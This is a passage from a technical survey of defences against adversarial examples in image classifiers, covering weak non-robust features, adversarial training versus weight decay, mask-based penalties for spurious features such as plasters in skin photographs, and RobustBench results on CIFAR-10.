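| Score lost to an L∞ attack of 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Score lost to an L2 attack of length 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Together, the weak features can contribute as much to the score as the strong one while incurring one-sixteenth of the L2 penalty. Ridge regression therefore keeps weight on all of them, and a stronger penalty makes the model depend on them more. With half the squared error as the loss and unlimited data, when the strong feature is right, they supply 77% of the score without a penalty and 91% at λ = 1. An attack with ε = 0.08 reduces accuracy to below 1% in both cases. The ordinary model in Tsipras's theorem is a support vector machine, which also has an L2 penalty. Its accuracy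 is above 99% on clean inputs and below 1% on attacked ones.

Ridge regression would be a good choice against an L2 attacker. Moving the weak features' average to zero takes a change of length 4, while reversing the strong feature takes a change slightly longer than 1. An L2 attack of length 1.5 therefore defeats any model that uses only the strong feature, but a model that averages the weak features still gets 99.4% of inputs right.

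An L1 penalty does remove the weak features. Using half the squared error again, the strong feature alone gets a weight of 0.9 − λ, where 0.9 is its average product with the label. The average product of a weak feature with the remaining error is then

$$0.04 - 0.036\,(0.9-\lambda) \;=\; 0.0076 + 0.036\,\lambda$$

The weights on the weak features stay at zero if the penalty λ is at least 0.0079. This threshold is low because the strong feature already explains most of the label. If the strong feature were right only 70% of the time, the threshold would be 0.034, and without that feature it would be 0.04. In either case, a penalty of 0.01, which is enough in the original model, would keep every weak feature, and the attack would succeed again.

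Adversarial training's threshold is 0.04 in all these cases, because it depends on what the attacker can reverse. If there were no strong feature, it would set every weight to zero and leave the model guessing, which is the best that any model can do against that attacker. The L1 penalty would also discard weak features that the attacker has no way to change. (In a finite sample, chance correlations raise the thresholds for both defences.)

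Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, with ε = 0.2. The ordinary model gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training dropped pixels below a certain correlation, and the L1 norm of the weights fell from 41 to 14. On the training images, clean accuracy fell from 98% to 94%, while robust accuracy rose from 14% to 76%. But ordinary training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust model. A defender can select features directly like this when single inputs are meaningful features.

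Such selection is harder for neural networks because they have to build their own features. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) analysed a two-layer convolutional network on data with sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones. They proved that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, and that adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

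### When attack and training take turns

The threshold of 0.04 comes from writing the attacker's best move as a formula and substituting it into the loss. Balcan and colleagues also modelled the usual procedure, which alternates between attack and training, as a game in which each side makes its best reply to the other's last move.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the weak features have positive weights. The attacker shifts the features' averages from 0.04y to −0.06y. A model fully retrained on these examples gives the features negative weights, so the attacker shifts the original averages the other way, to 0.14y, and the next model's weights are positive again. The overshoot from a stored batch of attacks is thus repeated every round. Balcan's group proved that the weights never settle if ε is more than twice the weak features' average and the number of weak features and the L2 penalty are both large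 enough.

The game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither side can improve on alone. The model is the same in every equilibrium, and it gives zero weight to each feature whose average is no larger than ε. In the equilibrium that Balcan's group constructed, the attacker shifts each weak feature by only 0.04, which erases its information without reversing it, so the defender gains nothing by giving the feature positive or negative weight.

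In an experiment with about 2,000 features, the strong feature was right 70% of the time. Alternating best replies produced a model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while training on the formula produced one with 70% on both.

Ordinary adversarial training mostly avoids the problem because it updates the model only slightly between attacks. When Balcan's group trained linear models to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, the two methods were about equally robust with one gradient step per attack. With two steps, the alternating method's robust accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, and with three, it fell by almost 20.

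### Features or bugs?

Researchers have disputed whether real images contain many such weak features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to the image. They argued that ordinary networks learn many features that are useful but not robust, and that attacks work by changing those features.

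Their main experiment started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class, altered the image slightly until the network classified it as that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have done no better than chance (10%).

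| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs, mostly of animals, sorted into a few broad classes.)

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise dogs by their visible shape will call real dogs cats. The new network got the right answers, so it must have learned from something in the alterations. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the random-target version on five sets of medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

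Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. He made them by changing an image so that it fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, gave the right answer. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD attacks did so 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed target class for each true class. The network trained on his examples got 2.5% of the original test images right, compared with 23.7% for the one trained on PGD examples. Because his alterations taught the new network nothing useful, it learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

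Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no fragile features. Every image is all black or all white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black stored as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier is robust to any L∞ change of up to 0.9. But when a network was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

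Ilyas's group replied that they had never claimed useful features explain every adversarial example. As long as useful features explain some, fixing the bugs will not make a model robust.

The choice of defence depends on which explanation applies. A bug contributes nothing to accuracy on clean images, so a penalty that smooths the model, or stopping training earlier, can remove it with little loss of accuracy. A useful feature lowers the training loss, so a general penalty will not target it specifically. The defender has to specify which changes the model should ignore, as in adversarial training, and accept some loss of clean accuracy.

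In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and checked how much the attack changed the copies' combined output. By the loosest of their three cut-offs, an attack counts as a bug if it changes that output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. Among PGD attacks that succeeded against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% were bugs at ε = 1/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

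Sharpness-aware minimisation is a form of regularisation that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. At ε = 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it did not make the useful features harder to change. The average L∞ change needed to alter them was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was below 1% with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, while adversarial training gave 61.6%.

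These results suggest that regularisation helps mainly against very small attacks. Bugs still exist at larger radii, and Nakkiran found plenty at 8/255 by looking for them, but PGD tends to find features instead when the radius is large enough. Even in the adversarially trained network, bugs made up 37% of the successful attacks at 8/255.

The test also counts any weakness that retrained copies share as a feature, but they might share it because of the training method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features were much less useful for methods that learn without labels, and they regard these features as shortcuts specific to one kind of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, interference between a network's hidden features.

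Another option is to remove the fragile features from the data. Ilyas's group rebuilt each training image so that it contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and got 42.2% robust accuracy at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. They found signs that the new network had again learned non-robust features from the cleaned images. Choosing the right pixels was enough for a linear model, but a network can still build new fragile features from the data it is given.

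### The cost in clean accuracy

In the Tsipras model, giving up the weak features costs five points of clean accuracy. The cost for real images is often higher.

| Data | Training attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | 99.3% | 97.4% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | Tsipras and colleagues |
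| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| PathMNIST | L∞, 4/255 | 88.6% | 76.1% | Mouton and colleagues |

Mixing clean images into the training batches recovers some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, batches of half clean and half adversarial images raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust models still have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary models with the same architecture.

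Losing these features may not explain the whole drop in clean accuracy, since adversarial training is also harder than standard training and can need more data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were very few training images, but the advantage disappeared as they added more.

Fragile features can also mislead a model on images that nobody has attacked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10% of them, and the robust network alone on 4%. Blurring away fine detail let the ordinary network correctly classify 32% of the images that it alone had got wrong. Any two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so fragile features need not explain the whole 4%. Still, the robust network's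 net loss of about six points in accuracy combines losses on some images with gains on others.

Adversarially trained networks can be more accurate than ordinary ones when test images differ from the training images. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on medical images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. On PathMNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.9%, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

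### Shifting weight onto the background

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on features it should ignore. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studied spurious features, such as the water behind a water bird, which correlate with the label but add no information beyond the core features.

Suppose a core feature determines the answer and a spurious one is nearly a copy of it. Weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) then give almost the same predictions. But the L2 norm of the weights is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so an L2 attacker can shift the output 29% less when the model uses both features, because the same budget has to be spread over two inputs. L2 adversarial training therefore favours putting some weight on the spurious feature. So does ridge regression, because its penalty is the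 squared norm, which falls by half.

An L∞ attacker can change both features at full strength, and the L1 norm of the weights is 1 whether the weight is on one feature or split between them, so splitting it doesn't reduce the damage. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it has the same effect on the prediction as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the L∞ attack does a third of the damage. Moayeri's group found the same pattern in linear regression, where training against L1 or L2 attacks increased the weight on spurious features, while training against L∞ attacks did so only when those features had a larger scale.

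They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained against L2 attacks and half against L∞ attacks. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or a random class, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random backgrounds. The results largely matched the theory. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten L2 models but only five of the ten L∞ models. For the L2 model with ε = 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same design.

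In another test on images of land and water birds, 95% of the training images showed a bird on its usual background. All the models adversarially trained with L2 perturbations, and 60% of those trained with L∞ perturbations, lost more accuracy than ordinarily trained models when the background was wrong. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on the finding that adversarial training can weaken a model in this way.

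A model can rely on the background and still make the gains seen on corrupted medical images, because blur and noise damage fragile features but leave the background in place. On ImageNet images with similar corruptions, the adversarially trained networks lost about the same share of their accuracy as ordinary ones, but they lost a larger share on photographs of household objects in unusual settings, where the background no longer helps.

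A spurious feature can make a model more robust to attack. Moayeri's group tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green according to their class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the trained networks did under attack on test images with the same tints. Such a feature is hard for the attacker to reverse, so adversarial training does not discourage the model from using it, even though it is unrelated to the object in the picture.

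For weakly predictive features, L∞ adversarial training is better justified than an explicit penalty if the attacker can change every input a little. It excludes features according to whether the attacker can reverse them, whereas the right L1 penalty depends on which other features are available, and L2 weight decay favours the wrong features. But adversarial training can keep a background that the attacker cannot easily change, just as it keeps the object itself, so someone has to specify that the background is irrelevant to make the model ignore it.

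## When people mark which features are irrelevant

Sometimes people can identify the irrelevant features. In a collection of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), about half of the benign lesions have a coloured plaster beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. A network trained on these photographs learns to treat a plaster as a sign of a benign lesion. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this rule, because it holds throughout the training data. Someone has to specify that plasters have nothing to do with cancer, usually with a mask that marks the irrelevant pixels in each image. A marked feature is therefore irrelevant by human judgement, even if it predicts the training labels perfectly.

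### Penalising the slope

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the model's sensitivity to the marked features. Let M be 1 for each marked feature j of example n and 0 elsewhere, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives to class k. Training then minimises

$$\sum_n L(\theta,x_n,y_n) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,j}\Big(M_{nj}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nj}}\sum_k \log p_k(x_n)\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

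The middle term charges for the squared gradient on the marked inputs, and the last term is ordinary weight decay. (Marking every input would penalise the gradient over the whole image.)

For a linear model with two classes, the middle term is λ₁(1 − 2p)²wⱼ² for each marked weight wⱼ, where p is the probability of either class. This is weight decay on the marked weights alone, and it reaches 96% of full strength when the model is 99% confident. If the penalty used the gradient of the probability instead of the gradient of its logarithm, it would almost vanish at that confidence. Ross and colleagues found the logarithm worked better in practice.

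One test of the penalty used Decoy MNIST, in which each training image has a 4 × 4 grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the patches were marked as irrelevant and the penalty was applied, test accuracy returned to the level for plain MNIST, about 96%.

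The penalty's strength, λ₁, is hard to choose because validation images usually contain the same misleading feature, so a model that relies on it still scores well. Ross's group recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss, though values off by a factor of ten did little harm.

The penalty may not need many masks. In a toy task with two equally good rules, marking the pixels behind one rule in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made the network switch to the other. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough.

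### Zero slope at the training points

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) object in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that the penalty controls the slope only at the training points, so the model's output can still change a short distance away from them.

Suppose the marked feature v is the shade of a patch, which is 0 in every training image of class −1 and 1 in every image of class +1. A network with two hidden units can compute the score

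$$s(v) = -1 + 20\max(0,\,v-0.45) - 20\max(0,\,v-0.55)$$

The score is −1 until v = 0.45, rises to +1 by v = 0.55 and stays there. This network classifies every training image correctly from the patch alone, but its slope is zero at all of them, so the gradient penalty is also zero.

Weight decay can help because such a detour needs extra weights. A hidden unit with input weight a and output weight b contributes a slope of ab, and its squared weights add up to at least 2ab. To raise the score by 2 while staying flat at both v = 0 and v = 1, the network needs one unit to start the climb and another to stop it. Their squared weights add up to more than 8 even if the climb is as gradual as possible, and to at least 80 for the climb above.

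If the image also has a relevant feature that differs by g between the classes, one unit can detect it with a weight-decay penalty of 4/g. Weight decay therefore favours the relevant feature when g is above 0.5 and the patch when g is smaller. So even with weight decay, the gradient penalty may fail when the relevant feature is hard to detect, and that difficulty is often why the model took a shortcut.

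In a two-dimensional demonstration by Heo and colleagues, the gradient penalty alone gave a decision boundary that had the right direction at all the training points but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but weight decay also limits how sharply the network can respond to the features it needs.

### Perturbing only the marked features

The adversarial route changes the marked features and trains on the worst result:

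$$\sum_n\Big\{L(\theta,x_n,y_n) + \alpha\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\;x_n + M_n\odot\Delta,\;y_n)\Big\}$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the attacker can alter only what the mask covers. The radius ε can be much larger than in ordinary adversarial training because no change to a plaster can turn a benign lesion into a malignant one.

Heo's group approximated the maximum with PGD and with interval bound propagation. PGD searches for a damaging change. Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a range certain to contain every value each unit could take. It then trains the network on the worst combination of class scores within those ranges. The table shows both methods applied to the two-unit network, starting from a training image with v = 0.

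| Radius ε | True range of the score | Highest score PGD finds from v = 0 | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −1 to 1 | −1 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 | −10 to 10 |

At a radius of 0.3, the jump is out of range for both methods. At 0.6 it is within range, but PGD doesn't move because the slope at v = 0 is zero. A random start would help, but at this radius it has an 87.5% chance of landing on the same flat stretch. The interval bounds detect the problem but overestimate it, because they treat the two hidden units as if each could take its worst value independently. The overestimate compounds over many layers, and Heo's group recommend interval bounds only for small networks.

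The radius matters in practice too. On the group's own version of Decoy MNIST, training with PGD inside the mask gave a worst-group accuracy of 14% at ε = 0.1, 40% at ε = 1 and 51% at ε = 3. (Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group of test images the model handles worst. The groups here are the ten digits.)

Heo's group also proved how linear regression divides its weight after training with random noise on the marked features. Suppose D marked features all equal the correct answer in training, and one relevant feature equals the answer plus noise of variance 1/K. If the noise added to the marked features has variance 1, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(D + K), and the marked features share the rest. With K = 10, ten marked features get half of the total weight, and 392 marked features (half the pixels in an MNIST image) get 97.5%. Relying on many marked features is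 safe under random noise because the changes to them mostly cancel.

They present this as a weakness of perturbation in general when many features are marked, but it would not affect training on a true worst-case L∞ attack, because the changes in that attack do not cancel. In that training, having many marked features is a problem only because it makes the worst case harder to find.

### Measured results

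The comparison covered three tasks. The groups were the labels, except in the skin lesion task, where they were combinations of the label and whether a plaster was present. In Heo's version of Decoy MNIST, which is harder than the original, a block that indicates the label fills half of each image, and the block and the digit swap places at random. The plant task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones in images where the background also indicates the label. At test time, the researchers replaced the background with a constant colour.

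| Worst-group accuracy | Decoy MNIST, half the image marked | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise in the mask | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD in the mask | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds in the mask | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
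| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Perturbation clearly beat the gradient penalty on plant leaves. On skin lesions, the results varied by several points between the three runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

Combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds made by far the largest difference on Decoy MNIST. The gradient penalty alone reduced the slope on the decoy to almost nothing, but it also flattened the response to the digit, so the decoy's slope was still about a quarter of the digit's. Interval bounds alone cut that ratio to a twentieth but left much larger slopes overall. The combination removed most of the response to the decoy and kept the response to the digit.

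Heo's group also tested how much the networks still relied on the shortcut in the skin photographs, by painting over the plasters in images of benign lesions with an average colour. The accuracy of the PGD-trained network fell from 99% to 62%, and that of the network trained with interval bounds fell from 98.5% to 82%. The two lower figures varied by about 17 points between runs, but neither method had made the network ignore the plaster.

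Training took 2.3 times as long as usual with the gradient penalty, 4.9 times with PGD, and 2.2 times with interval bounds. Using PGD and the gradient penalty together took seven times as long.

### Limiting the slope over a region

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) merged the two approaches. They penalise the steepest slope anywhere within the region that the attacker can reach:

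$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|M\odot\nabla_x f(x+M\odot\Delta)\big\|_2$$

If the slope of the model's output f with respect to the marked features is at most G throughout the region, then by the mean value theorem, changing those features by at most ε changes the output by at most Gε. This argument is enough to justify the method. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser bound, and their more complicated proof wrongly assumes that a small slope cannot change quickly.

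In the two-unit example, the penalty now includes the slope of 20 between the training points, as long as ε is above 0.45. But the maximum is again hard to find. One version of the method takes the worst of several random samples, another searches by gradient, and a third computes interval bounds on the slope. A gradient search would fail here because the slope is constant except at the two kinks.

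The next table gives their worst-group accuracies. They used the original Decoy MNIST, with its small patches, so the figures are not comparable with Heo's. Decoy DERM adds similar patches to photographs of skin conditions.

| Worst-group accuracy | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
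| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Steepest slope, random samples | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Steepest slope, gradient search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Steepest slope, interval bounds | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The version with interval bounds did best on every task except ISIC, but its accuracy was sensitive to the choice of network and fell quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers. The gradient search also worked on text. When a single added word indicated whether a film review was positive, the search raised worst-group accuracy from 0.1% to 83%, compared with 65% for the gradient penalty at the training points.

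### How much weight decay contributes

Ghitu's group then kept all the training images but removed a growing share of the masks. The ordinary gradient penalty and Heo's interval bounds lost accuracy quickly, while the version with interval bounds on the slope kept its accuracy until no masks were left.

But the researchers had also reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, because in an earlier run with weight decay fixed at its tuned value, every method that used weight decay had performed about equally well regardless of the number of masks. On Decoy MNIST, moving weight decay away from the tuned value quickly hurt most methods, while removing masks made no visible difference. Much of the apparent benefit of having more masks therefore came from the stronger weight decay that accompanied them.

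Ghitu's group suggest that weight decay may have contributed more than the masks to the results of many earlier methods, or was at least necessary for them. This supports Heo's claim that the gradient penalty relies on smoothing from another source, but also raises doubts about Heo's own method. Weight decay may help because the patch covers only 16 pixels, and an L2 penalty favours evidence spread over many inputs. The main comparison has no model trained with weight decay alone, which would show how much the masks add.

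The version with interval bounds on the slope used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, and adding some made little difference. On Decoy DERM, a harder task with larger patches, both weight decay and the number of masks mattered for most methods.

### Deleting or replacing the marked region

A defender who has masks could also delete what they cover. If the irrelevant feature is always the same column of a table, deletion is the obvious choice, but it has to happen both in training and in use. Ross's group added four measurements of iris flowers to data on breast tumours so that the flowers helped predict the label. Deleting the flower measurements only from the test data reduced a network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, because it had learned to rely on them. Deleting a feature only from the training data creates an unused dimension, whose leftover weights respond when the feature reappears.

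Deletion is harder when the region differs from image to image, because the model then needs a mask for every new image. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses a second network to supply any missing masks. At test time, the method replaces everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the image. The mask only has to cover the lesion roughly. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes letting the network process the whole image and then zeroing its internal features at background positions. This approach also needs a mask at test time, and information from the background can leak into the features kept for the foreground.

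Leaving out whole images can work too. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained a skin-cancer classifier without the photographs that contained plasters. On test images without plasters, its F1 score, which combines missed cancers and false alarms, was 0.59, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training and 0.61 for their own penalty. The gradient penalty scored only 0.46, although its memory use limited how much they could tune it. Dropping images is impossible when every image has the misleading feature, as in Decoy MNIST.

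Replacing the marked region at random during training avoids the need for masks at test time. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. For a dataset of land and water birds, they needed hand-made masks for only 287 images, about 5% of the training set, and used these to train a second network that marked the rest.

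When every training bird was on its usual background, an ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 33%. Background swapping raised this to 92%. The next-best method, which had exact masks for every image, reached 79%. The comparison did not include gradient penalties or attacks within the mask.

Swapping in a random background removes information that small random noise leaves behind. A noisy copy of a lake still looks like a lake, but a background drawn at random is linked to the bird's label only by chance, like the coin flip recorded beside each image. In the regression example with D marked features, swapping would reduce their total weight to zero, however many there were. It protects against backgrounds like those used in training, but not against the worst possible background.

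*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradient penalty with a milder form of randomisation, which kept the original images and added copies with the marked region randomised. On small pictures of clothing with a misleading corner patch, ordinary training reached 58% test accuracy, the added copies 88% and the gradient penalty 89%, about the same as with no patch. The gradient penalty needed a few dozen masks to overcome the patch, and the added copies needed considerably more.

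### When the mask is wrong or the feature moves

A mask that covers too little harms some defences more than others. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only part of each patch on the clothing pictures, the gradient penalty's gain over ordinary training fell from 31 percentage points to 24. The gain from added copies fell from 29 points to 3, because part of the patch was still visible in every copy.

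For methods that limit the slope, a mask that covers too much does more harm than one that covers too little. Ghitu's group enlarged, shrank, shifted and misplaced their masks. Shrinking them had little effect, while enlarging them did the most damage because the network then had to ignore pixels it needed. Deleting the covered pixels makes an oversized mask even more harmful, because the network can't use those pixels at all. Ross's group chose a penalty partly so that strong evidence in a wrongly marked region could still influence the model.

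Automatic masks can introduce errors. Rieger and colleagues found the plasters by looking for areas whose colour differed from typical Caucasian skin. This rule could also mark darker skin or an unusually coloured lesion as irrelevant.

If a feature moves, a mask for its old position may no longer help. Suppose every plaster in the training data is on the left, and an attacker puts one on the right. In a fully connected network, the pixels on the right have their own weights, and no mask has covered those pixels. A convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, so some of the protection should carry over. Training with the feature in many positions is safer. Decoy MNIST, for example, puts the feature in a randomly chosen corner.

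The skin photographs have a more serious gap. Someone who wants a malignant lesion to pass as benign would add a plaster to it. But the malignant training images have no plasters and therefore no masks, so neither the gradient penalty nor perturbation within the mask covers this change. Pasting plasters onto malignant images during training would cover it.

Even a perfect mask covers only the features someone thought to mark. After penalising reliance on the plasters, Friedrich's group found that their network was using the dark corners of some photographs instead. None of the six methods they tested improved accuracy on their skin data, perhaps because of other shortcuts like this one.

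For a non-linear network, perturbing the marked region is better justified than penalising the slope at the training points. People who mark a region as irrelevant are judging that the answer should stay the same whatever the region contains, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to how the network responds to other contents. The penalty matches that judgement much better when it limits the slope across all the contents the region could have. But if the defender can produce realistic replacements for the region, swapping them in is simpler than either defence and can cover changes that the masks leave out, such as an added plaster.

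## Image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Nobody can list the irrelevant directions for a network trained on photographs, because a pixel that shows sky in one image can show a wing in the next, and the network combines pixels into learned features. A defence has to weaken the network's response to irrelevant directions without a mask or list to identify them, while preserving its response to the object.

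### A small network against a large one

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor tested weight decay on CIFAR-10. They compared a four-layer network trained with an L2 penalty to two networks from Mądry's group, one with adversarial training and one without. Their network had 184,800 parameters. Mądry's were both WideResNets, which were much deeper and had about 250 times as many parameters.

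One test swapped values between randomly chosen pixels, separately for red, green and blue. People can still recognise the objects when 26% of the values have moved.

| Network | Parameters | Trained on PGD examples? | Accuracy with 26% of values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with L2 decay | 184,800 | Yes | 63.1% |
| Mądry's defended network | about 46 million | Yes | 31.7% |
| Mądry's undefended network | about 46 million | No | 15.4% |

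The small network was also adversarially trained. After 50 passes through the data, Galloway's group switched to PGD examples for the remaining 200, with the same attack settings as Mądry's group (seven steps and ε = 8/255, or 8 brightness levels out of 255). The table therefore doesn't compare weight decay with adversarial training, because both networks were adversarially trained and they differ in weight decay, size, depth and several other respects.

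Galloway's group also trained the same small network without the L2 penalty, which is a better control. The penalty helped against swapping mostly when they swapped fewer than 20% of the values or between 40% and 90%. The 26% in the table falls between those ranges, so most of the 31-point lead probably came from the network's design. For example, its first layer processes patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which may average out scattered noise.

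Unlike random swaps, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack searches for a network's weaknesses. It uses the gradient to choose a few values and sets them to full brightness. When it could change 1% of the values, its success rate on 100 images was 28.4% against Mądry's defended network and 26.9% against the small one. A test on only ten images gave rates of 33% and 20%.

Under PGD attacks, Mądry's defended network was more accurate up to about ε = 40/255, and the small network was more accurate beyond that. The small network's lead means little, because its accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at ε = 16/255, and random guessing would give 10%.

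Adding decay to adversarial training gave a modest gain at smaller radii. For ε below 16/255, it usually raised the small network's accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 points, with a maximum gain of 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without decay did better. The CIFAR-10 comparison includes no network trained with decay alone.

### Shrinking the weights of many layers

Galloway's group also explained why weight decay is harder to justify in a deep network. Suppose a network has l layers of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), with no biases and no normalisation. Multiplying every weight by a positive number c then multiplies every class score by

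$$c^{\,l}$$

With c = 0.9 and four layers, the scores fall to 66% of their former size. The highest score is still the highest, so the network gives the same answers and the same attacks succeed. Weight decay can only help by changing what the network learns. As in logistic regression, smaller scores keep training from ignoring the images the network already classifies correctly.

Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which divides each signal by its standard deviation, so shrinking the weights just before such a layer barely changes the layer's output. Weight decay still affects the size of later training steps, but it no longer directly limits the network's sensitivity.

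### The best results under standard attacks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking allows L∞ changes of up to 8/255. These entries show how the defences have done:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
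| Adversarial training, Mądry's group (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Curvature penalty, small network (2019) | 83.1% | 38.5% |
| Fast adversarial training, similar small network (2020) | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| Best entry (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The curvature penalty grows with how quickly the loss gradient changes near each training image. A network trained with this penalty had almost the same clean accuracy as a network of similar size trained with fast adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was about five percentage points lower.

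All top ten entries use adversarial training or build on an adversarially trained network. Several other approaches near the bottom of the list failed almost completely. Manifold regularisation has a robust accuracy of 1.4%, and a method that regularises the input gradients to look like images has 0.3%.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to an adversarially trained network, scored 75.3% and would have ranked first. A stronger attack designed to get around the filter lowered its score to 73.1%.

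Much of the progress since 2018 has come from more data and larger networks. One WideResNet design reached 57.1% robust accuracy without extra data in a 2020 entry and 70.7% with 50 million synthetic images in a 2023 entry, although the training methods also differed. The best entry used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the real training set. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that such training takes over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

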